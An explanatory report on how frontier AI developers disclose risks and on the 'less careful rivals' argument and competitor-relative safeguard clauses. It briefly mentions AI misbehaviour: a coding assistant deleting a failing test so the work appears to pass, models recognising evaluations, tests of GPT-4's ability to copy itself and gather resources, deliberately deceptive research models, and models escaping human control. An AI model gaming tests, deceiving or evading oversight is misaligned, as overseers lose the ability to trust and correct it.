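# How AI developers disclose the dangers of their systems, and how to judge whether the disclosure is adequate

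## What a risk disclosure is and where AI developers make one

The harms that AI companies publicly disclose depend a great deal on where they disclose them, even when the models are the same. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, tells users on the help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* that Claude can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact, and it advises them to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

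Both texts are risk disclosures. A risk disclosure is any statement in which a developer tells people outside the company what harm its systems have done or could do. The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

### How large the harm is, and what causes it

The least serious dangers that developers disclose are errors a user can catch. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations, and references to nonexistent studies. Such an error wastes a few minutes if the reader checks it, but does much more harm if a lawyer copies it into a court filing.

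Next is serious harm, which injures particular people or firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, mentions false medical information, stolen user data and chatbots that make self-harm easier. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, and legislators set their own numerical thresholds for it. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future.

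Catastrophic and existential risks differ more than the phrase "catastrophic or existential" suggests. After a catastrophe, survivors can investigate and change the rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that this method fails where the first accident is irreversible. The same difficulty affects disclosure. A company can count its chatbot's factual errors and publish the rate, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count, so anything it tells the public about that risk is a forecast based on indirect evidence such as laboratory tests.

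Brundage and colleagues sort the causes of harm into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction. Any of these can lead to minor or severe harm. For example, a criminal can use a model to polish a phishing email or to help build a weapon.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. It can be trivial, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test so that a program appears to work, but it is also the mechanism behind most scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Developers test for it, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative. Risks can also arise during internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Brundage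 and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer.

### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Two companies can both describe a risk as "low" and mean different quantities. A street with swimming pools shows how.

Suppose five houses on a street have unfenced pools, and each pool has a 10 in 10,000 chance per year of a child drowning in it. The street's absolute risk, the total chance of the harm whoever causes it, is about 50 in 10,000. A sixth family builds a pool with a fence that cuts its risk by nine tenths, from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. That 1 in 10,000 is the pool's residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The street's absolute risk rises to about 51 in 10,000.

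Marginal risk is the risk that something adds compared with a stated baseline, so the family's marginal risk depends on the baseline. If the plot would otherwise have stayed a lawn, the family has added 1 in 10,000. If another buyer would have dug an open pool there, the total would have reached 60 in 10,000, and the family can claim to have made the street safer by 9 in 10,000, even though the total rose that year. Both marginal figures are correct, but a parent deciding whether to let a child play outside needs the total risk, which is 51 in 10,000.

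AI developers face the same choice of baseline. They can compare the world with their model to a world without it, or to one in which a competitor already sells something similar. The second comparison underlies the less-careful-rivals argument, which is that a careful company should build dangerous AI because otherwise less careful ones will lead. The argument has some merit, since such rivals may exist. But the size of the benefit depends on the company's guess about what others would have done, and the company profits from that guess.

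### The channels

Developers make these statements in at least seven kinds of document, three of which have names that are easy to confuse. A system card, also called a model card, is a report published with a model that describes the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and risks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy, for current and future models, on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. In a risk report, a developer must use evidence to argue for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose with safeguards in place.

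| Channel | Main audience | Author | Who checks it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' essays and testimony | Public, legislators, future staff | Chief executives and their advisers | Journalists and critics, after the fact | Mostly lost reputation; possible prosecution for knowingly false testimony to Congress |
| System cards | Researchers, business customers, press | The developer's research and safety teams | Outside testers on some topics, usually at the developer's invitation | Lost reputation; in California, possible fines for false statements about catastrophic risk |
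| Safety frameworks | Regulators, researchers, the developer's own staff | Safety and policy teams, with executives' approval | Regulators in part; independent raters of the published text | Lost reputation; in California, possible fines if the developer breaks its own framework |
| Risk reports | Regulators, researchers, company boards | The developer's safety teams | Internal reviewers; sometimes an outside group with access to unpublished material | Much the same as for system cards |
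| Incident reports | Victims, regulators, public | Security and legal teams | Victims and investigators who hold their own records | Lawsuits and regulatory penalties |
| Investor filings | Buyers of shares | Executives and lawyers, with the underwriting banks | SEC staff, for compliance with disclosure rules | Investor lawsuits and SEC enforcement |
| Terms of use and on-screen notices | Users and business customers | Lawyers and product teams | Nobody beforehand; courts and consumer agencies in a dispute | Possible consumer-protection claims |

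The investor filing has the most formal checks. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft, it noted that it could go public only after the SEC completed its review. But SEC staff check only whether the company has told investors what the rules require, and do not test models for misalignment. They ask whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it. That standard is poorly suited to dangers that fall mainly on people who own no shares.

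Developers also disclose dangers informally, in essays, interviews and social-media posts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's article. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (the work of making a model's aims match its developer's), put it above 10% within the decade. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, reported Hubinger's remark and argued that such statements had carried unusually little risk for Anthropic because they helped to distinguish it from its competitors, whereas officers and directors must sign a prospectus. That is a fair point about incentives, but it does not settle which channel deserves more trust. A company gains some legal protection by listing a danger in a prospectus, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue later,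 while an employee who posts a frightening estimate gains little.

Developers' motive to protect themselves is clearest in their terms of use. AI Directory's *AI companies warn not to rely on chatbot answers in contracts*, a summary of reporting by the news site TechCrunch, describes agreements in which providers decline to guarantee error-free results and pass responsibility to the customer. These warnings help careful users, but they also determine who pays for errors.

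System cards contain the technical detail, and their form varies by company. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish long cards with safety tests for their leading models, and that OpenAI's include results from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes". Meta had written 22 system cards, most of them to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Readers comparing two companies therefore often find that they have answered different questions.

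Developers can reasonably defend limiting what outsiders can verify, because a full account of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack would itself help attackers, and a full account of the safeguards would help people get round them. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and therefore conclude that independent auditors should see the private material and publish their findings, as financial auditors do. They argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold details from such auditors than from the public.

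### From model cards to legal duties

The modern practice began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, circulated in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. It proposed that developers attach a short document to each machine-learning model, setting out its intended uses, how they had tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of the worked examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. The paper was mainly concerned with unfair or unreliable results when a model was used on people or for tasks it didn't suit.

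The system card that OpenAI published with its model GPT-4 in March 2023 covered risks ranging from false answers and biased content to weapons, cyberattacks and "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model. One group, the Alignment Research Center, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this in preliminary tests. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make the subject respectable to discuss, and they largely succeeded. Critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms and made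 the companies' products sound more impressive. The statement disclosed little about the danger, since the signatories did not say how likely extinction was, explain how AI might cause it, or mention their own companies' models.

Governments then asked for something more specific, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, define the level of risk they would regard as intolerable, and hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already issued such policies in 2023. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks by the time of their study. In 2025 and 2026, part of this voluntary practice became a legal duty through the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, and through California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and they may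 have to pay up to $1 million for each violation of the framework they wrote. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation.

### True, complete, usable

People arguing about whether a company has been honest about the dangers of its systems often confuse three separate questions: whether its statement is true, whether it is complete, and whether readers can use it to make a decision.

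Truth is the easiest standard to meet, because cautious wording is almost always true. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" will be true of every version of ChatGPT. A claim that a technology "could" cause a catastrophe can be refuted only by proving that it could not. Truth is a demanding standard only when the developer commits to something that could turn out wrong, such as a test score, a date or a probability.

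Completeness is harder to judge from outside because the reader cannot see what is missing. The family with the fenced pool may describe the fence accurately but leave out that the latch broke last week. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues note that public documents about AI rarely contain the precise conditions of a test or enough evidence to tell whether its result holds elsewhere, and that outsiders cannot know whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A document's length doesn't show whether it is complete, since even a long one can omit the most important result.

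A statement can pass both tests and still be useless. For example, on the day Anthropic's shares first traded, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well have meant it, but he did not say how much confidence is enough or who decides, so an outsider could not tell whether he had kept the promise. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in the frameworks, where companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". The researchers suggest that such documents work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Whether a disclosure is useful also depends on the reader. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs error rates on medical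 questions. A legislator deciding whether to let anyone build the next model needs an estimate of absolute risk, which a system card for a single product is unlikely to provide.

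## The argument that less careful rivals justify building

A company that warns AI could cause human extinction but keeps building it needs to justify doing so. Developers most often argue that less careful rivals would otherwise lead.

### How developers put it

OpenAI adopted a version of the argument in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. The company reasoned that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence what AI did to society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

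Anthropic explained why it builds advanced models in its March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety". Its main reason was that some safety problems appear only in the most advanced models, so researchers who want to study those problems need an organisation that builds such models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an example of this research that summer, when Evan Hubinger was trying to make a version of Claude that deceived its users, in order to learn which training methods would remove the deception. Anthropic also wrote in the essay that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had at first kept Claude for safety research.

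By 2026 Anthropic was talking more about its rivals. In the February revision of its safety framework, it argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*). In June it wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, would be good but "could leave everyone less safe" if the least cautious developers caught up. The columnist Parmy Olson quotes the June passage in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* and calls the reasoning circular.

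The bluntest version dates from the autumn, when Anthropic, according to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, commented "you can't do safety from second place" after leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. This is one of several complaints Calvin made about the company, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi. Dario Amodei answered Calvin at length and, by Mowshowitz's summary, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

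*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument, and a more careful one. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei says Anthropic could in this way reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and adds that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

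In another version the rival is China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build either deprives humanity of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic had already asked for strict export controls to secure American leadership in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post in 2024 that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape AI and that there was no third option. The China version also changes the harm. A careless company might lose control of its system, whereas the fear about an authoritarian state is largely that its system will work and the government will use it to dominate people. A developer that uses both versions of the argument should say which catastrophe it means.

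### The arithmetic

The argument needs four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI even if this company does not.
2. The company is more careful than the developers who would take its place.
3. Being at the frontier lets it lower the risk, through its own models and through its influence on others.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race so much that this gain disappears.

Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe if the company abstains, d the reduction that its care brings about, and a the increase from the acceleration it causes. If the company builds, the chance of catastrophe is

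p1 = p0 − d + a

Building therefore lowers the risk only if d is greater than a. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | p0 | d | a | p1 | Effect of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20% | 5 points | 2 points | 17% | 3 points safer |
| Much more dangerous world | 60% | 5 points | 2 points | 57% | 3 points safer |
| Stronger acceleration | 20% | 5 points | 7 points | 22% | 2 points more dangerous |

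The argument succeeds equally well in both cases, but the remaining risk of catastrophe is about one in six in the basic case, while in the second catastrophe is more likely than not. In either case, a company could truthfully announce that it had made the world 3 points safer, so a disclosure that gives only the comparison doesn't reveal p1, the absolute risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, shows how easily a developer can leave out p1. For each danger, Anthropic assesses two risks, neither of which is p1. The "marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The "absolute" risk is what the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute risk helps in deciding whether Anthropic's standards are good enough for every developer, but it leaves out the less careful rivals, which are the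 reason Anthropic gives for building.

Amodei's and Hubinger's personal estimates of the danger come closer, because they are forecasts about the actual world, where Anthropic builds. A reader who accepts them still needs an estimate of p0 to judge whether the company is helping.

The choice of p0 also favours the company. Amodei compares the present world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist. But its founders could instead have used their time and money to run a research institute that didn't compete for the lead, or to campaign for binding limits on every developer. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that there are many other ways to have a positive impact. A fair test would compare building with the best of those alternatives.

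### Would someone else build it anyway?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from 2022. Amodei has said that he held back a powerful model that summer because he worried about the risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so one company's restraint delayed the public race by months at most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument in February 2026, when he told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

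Yet OpenAI, the competitor that released ChatGPT, had itself grown out of worry about a less trustworthy rival. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes the sequence in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic, and later of xAI, distrusted OpenAI. The premise is now largely true, but partly because earlier founders acted on it, and each new company gave the next founders another rival to worry about.

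Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, goes further in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He blames the companies for the race because they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Amodei's reply to Calvin partly answers this for Anthropic. He pointed out that the company backed California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that in June 2026 he publicly called for giving the government the power to block model releases. Tegmark's criticism therefore fits the industry as a whole better than it fits Anthropic.

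The premise is weaker than it first looks when the rival is China. Häggström observes that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes with approval that Amodei accepts that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is that large, competition with China can justify staying ahead but not going as fast as possible.

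Amodei also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes people can build it safely, and neither reason depends on rivals. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. A company that would refuse even then is building because it wants the technology, rather than because its rivals are less careful.

### Care and influence

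Anthropic's best evidence that it is more careful is that it has made choices that cost it money. Amodei listed several for Calvin. The company's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own looser filters. Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence, which Amodei thinks probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some of them not public, forced Anthropic to make them.

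Even if Anthropic takes more care over each model than its rivals do, it may not be the safer company overall. A company in the lead is the first to meet each new danger, before anyone has seen how a model of that strength behaves. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The danger of being first may partly explain this remark. Adler is passing on second-hand opinion and gives no estimate, but a researcher can hold that opinion without thinking that Anthropic is careless.

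There is reasonable evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. Anthropic also says that other developers now widely use methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a written set of principles. In the clearest case, in September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

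The frameworks are weaker evidence than the evaluators, because governments were also pressing for them and companies may have arrived at the idea together. The evaluators' access has also been narrower than promised. Mowshowitz wrote in December that both companies were doing good things but were not granting full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei says that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care about it.

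It is harder to show that a company must lead the field to have this influence. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, before it had a product on sale. The work required a large model, but not the best-selling or most capable one. But a regulator may take a safeguard more seriously after a company has run it on a popular product and stayed in business. Anthropic makes this point in its *Risk Report*, where it says it can learn how to make such practices cheap only while it competes at the frontier.

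### How much it speeds up the race

In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic concedes that its own work may speed up the race and lists three ways this could happen. Other developers may train their models on Claude's outputs (a technique called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent). They may obtain Anthropic's ideas through leaks or by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment and computing power to the whole industry. The company writes that it may therefore help others build systems that are as dangerous as its own but may not have the same safeguards.

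It also argues that a could be negative, meaning that acceleration might reduce risk. Faster progress could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It could also bring very advanced AI while computing hardware is still relatively scarce, making later progress less explosive. However, faster progress leaves researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but too weak to be very dangerous, and governments less time to adapt. Anthropic concludes that the overall effect isn't obvious and is hard to quantify.

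This treats the argument's weakest premise candidly, but a reader who stops at the executive summary will miss it. In the summary, Anthropic states that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" but does not mention acceleration. When Anthropic repeats this conclusion near the end of the document, it adds the caveat that acceleration is difficult to analyse.

Some critics in the safety community believe that the rapid scaling of OpenAI's GPT models, and the founding of Anthropic to compete with them, brought dangerous AI closer by more than any safety work could make up for. They can cite the timing of the race after ChatGPT, but they can't know whether Google or a Chinese company would have done the same thing a little later if neither company had been founded. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field" but says that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Nobody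 has measured either a or d, so the argument remains unproven, though it hasn't been refuted.

### Objections that the arithmetic does not answer

Häggström asks the reader to imagine a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. He thinks AI developers have a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because they put billions of lives at risk, don't know the probability and have hardly asked anyone's permission. In his view, the prospect of another company going ahead explains their behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

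He wants democratic consent from informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He does not claim that every person should have a veto, since that would stop almost any large project. Amodei agrees in his September essay that society must have a say, and argues that slower progress would allow time for public debate, but the companies are still building.

Häggström also warns against judging one release at a time. If a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for each competitor's. After 35 such releases, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. The less-careful-rivals argument has the same defect, because a company can use it to justify each new model.

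Third, he argues that companies that reason this way behave like players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best individually and both end up worse off. Suppose the risk is 4% if two companies both abstain and 17% if both build, and each believes it would be 20% if only the other built. As long as one builds, the other lowers the risk by building too, and the risk ends up at 17% when it could have been 4%. A verifiable agreement to abstain would solve this problem for companies that cared only about safety, because each would abstain if it could be sure the other would. But a company that also wants the revenue has a reason to build whatever the other does.

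Calls to slow down together are therefore the companies' best reply. Amodei's September plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The evaluators are the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own, and the plan does not halt training. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month, saying the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

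Ben Pace, who helps run the web forum LessWrong, thinks nobody knows how to control very advanced AI. He objects that people who would find this hard to admit can focus instead on the fact that others will go ahead regardless. They can then say that they have a better chance than their rivals, when they ought to say that neither has a good chance. For example, a company with a 10% chance of success is twice as likely to succeed as a rival with a 5% chance, but it will still probably fail.

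One reply is that executives and their families would die with everyone else, so they have every reason to be honest with themselves. Pace answers that high stakes usually increase the pressure to rationalise. Amodei replies that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This would answer the objection if he supported it, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei believes it or how he would discover he was wrong.

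### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, a short attack on the company. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it ...". It accuses the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests, and urges people to reject Anthropic's attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that at least 80 people had signed.

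The letter's signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They also included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster (Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026)). They all believe that Anthropic is not what it claims to be, but with such different views, they can't all have signed because they think the total risk is too high. Exame adds that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

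The charge about pledges has a solid basis, since Anthropic dropped its commitment in February to pause even if other developers did not. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The charge about racing draws on Anthropic's prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company said there that having each Claude model help build the next could be a competitive advantage.

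The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says it argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin had also criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the text. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and was not satisfied. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed. An outsider could settle much of this dispute by reading the amendments Anthropic proposed to each bill.

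Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Later that month a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had sought to create a race to the top on safety.

### What a reader needs in order to check the argument

A company that justifies its work by pointing to worse rivals should publish the following:

- **The total risk if it builds.** This means a range for p1, over a stated period, with a definition of catastrophe that makes clear whether it includes domination by a government.
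- **The world it is comparing with.** The company should name the kind of rival it expects to take its place, say how much later that rival would reach the same capabilities, and explain what its own staff could do instead.
- **Its influence on others.** For each practice it claims to have spread, readers need to know who adopted it, whether they adopted all of it, and why the company had to be at the frontier for that to happen. On legislation, they need the text of its proposed amendments.
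- **Its effect on the speed of the race.** A rough range would do, with the main assumptions behind it.
- **What would make it stop.** A promise to stop if safety proves impossible needs a description of the evidence that would count, and someone outside the company who can see that evidence. The company should also say whether it would accept a verified pause that applied to everyone.

The argument depends on d being greater than a. Developers can fairly object that both quantities are very uncertain, but a company that can't give even a rough range for either has no good grounds for saying that d is greater. If the ranges overlap, the company should tell readers that it doesn't know whether its presence makes the world safer.

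## Safety rules that loosen when a competitor's are weaker

Developers point to less careful rivals to explain why they build dangerous models at all. Several have also written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks, as a reason to guard those models less strictly. They reason that if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own model cost money and protect hardly anyone.

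The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group in London, published a study of these clauses, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, in October 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a published framework. At least six of them used competitors' models as a baseline, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

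### From emergency exception to ordinary rule

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It argued that the additional risk from Anthropic "would be small". It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

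The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company, in a section headed "Marginal risk", to reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the reduction "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

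The other four clauses, as they stood in October 2025, are shorter and vaguer.

| Developer | What it compares | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Whether its model's capabilities are "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Weaker protection against theft of the model |
| Meta (February 2025) | Whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | The model never counts as critical |
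| Microsoft (February 2025) | What its model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models", which anyone can download | A lower danger rating |
| Amazon (February 2025) | What its model adds to public research and "existing tools", which may include competitors' models | The model stays below the threshold |

Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

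OpenAI first classifies a model as dangerous and may then reduce the safeguards, so it can announce the reduction. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider competitors' models earlier, while deciding how dangerous their own model is, so they may have no reduction to announce. OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using its marginal-risk clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review committee, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises in general terms to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it specifically promises to announce an adjustment only in the marginal-risk clause.

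Meta's test also has a problem when two companies sell models that could each enable the same attack. Each company can truthfully conclude that the attack could happen without its own model, so neither model counts as critical. Williams and colleagues describe a similar case in law. A worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

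### What a company must establish before loosening

The reasoning behind these clauses is sometimes right. Suppose a free, downloadable model already gives competent help with a cyberattack, and every criminal who wants that help knows about the model and can run it. Another company then protects few people by making its chatbot refuse the same request, and it might do more good by spending the money for that safeguard elsewhere.

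Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is intuitively reasonable, but they point out that in aviation it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare systems, but they do so to set a minimum standard, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

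Before loosening its safety rules, a company has to establish that the competitor's model has passed the danger threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that total risk would not rise meaningfully. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the frameworks of how companies would do this.

Developers struggle to establish the first point even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. Developers know much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. When a developer can't rule out a danger in its own model, it adds safeguards, but assuming the worst about a competitor's model gives it a reason to remove them. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by testing each other's models,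 as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

The competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess. A company may keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who only uses the model may not notice measures taken before release. A careful company that keeps its safeguards confidential may look careless and give its competitors a reason to loosen theirs. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. According to Williams and colleagues, developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than the other developer depends on these uncertain measurements.

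Whether total risk would rise depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the risk stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because different models have different strengths. An attacker might get a plan from one model and use another to correct it. The other two conditions can also fail. For example, a criminal may use the best-known chatbot without realising that a more dangerous one exists.

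Accidents increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a small competitor's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation per million and handles 10 million conversations a day, so it gives 10 dangerous answers a day. A larger company's chatbot gives such advice in only one conversation per 10 million but handles 100 million a day, so it also gives 10. If the larger company drops to its competitor's standard, its chatbot will give 100 dangerous answers a day, and the combined total will rise from 20 to 110. The company could still truthfully tell the public that its chatbot was no worse than one already on the market.

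These frameworks deal with catastrophic harm and mostly don't cover bad medical advice, but the number of dangerous models also matters for loss of control. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, assuming the two risks are independent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. This is more speculative, but the risk nearly doubles even without this effect.

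### How small increases add up

The clauses allow a company to increase the risk a little, even if it makes all these judgements correctly. OpenAI describes the limit with the word "meaningfully" and Anthropic used "small", but neither company gave a number.

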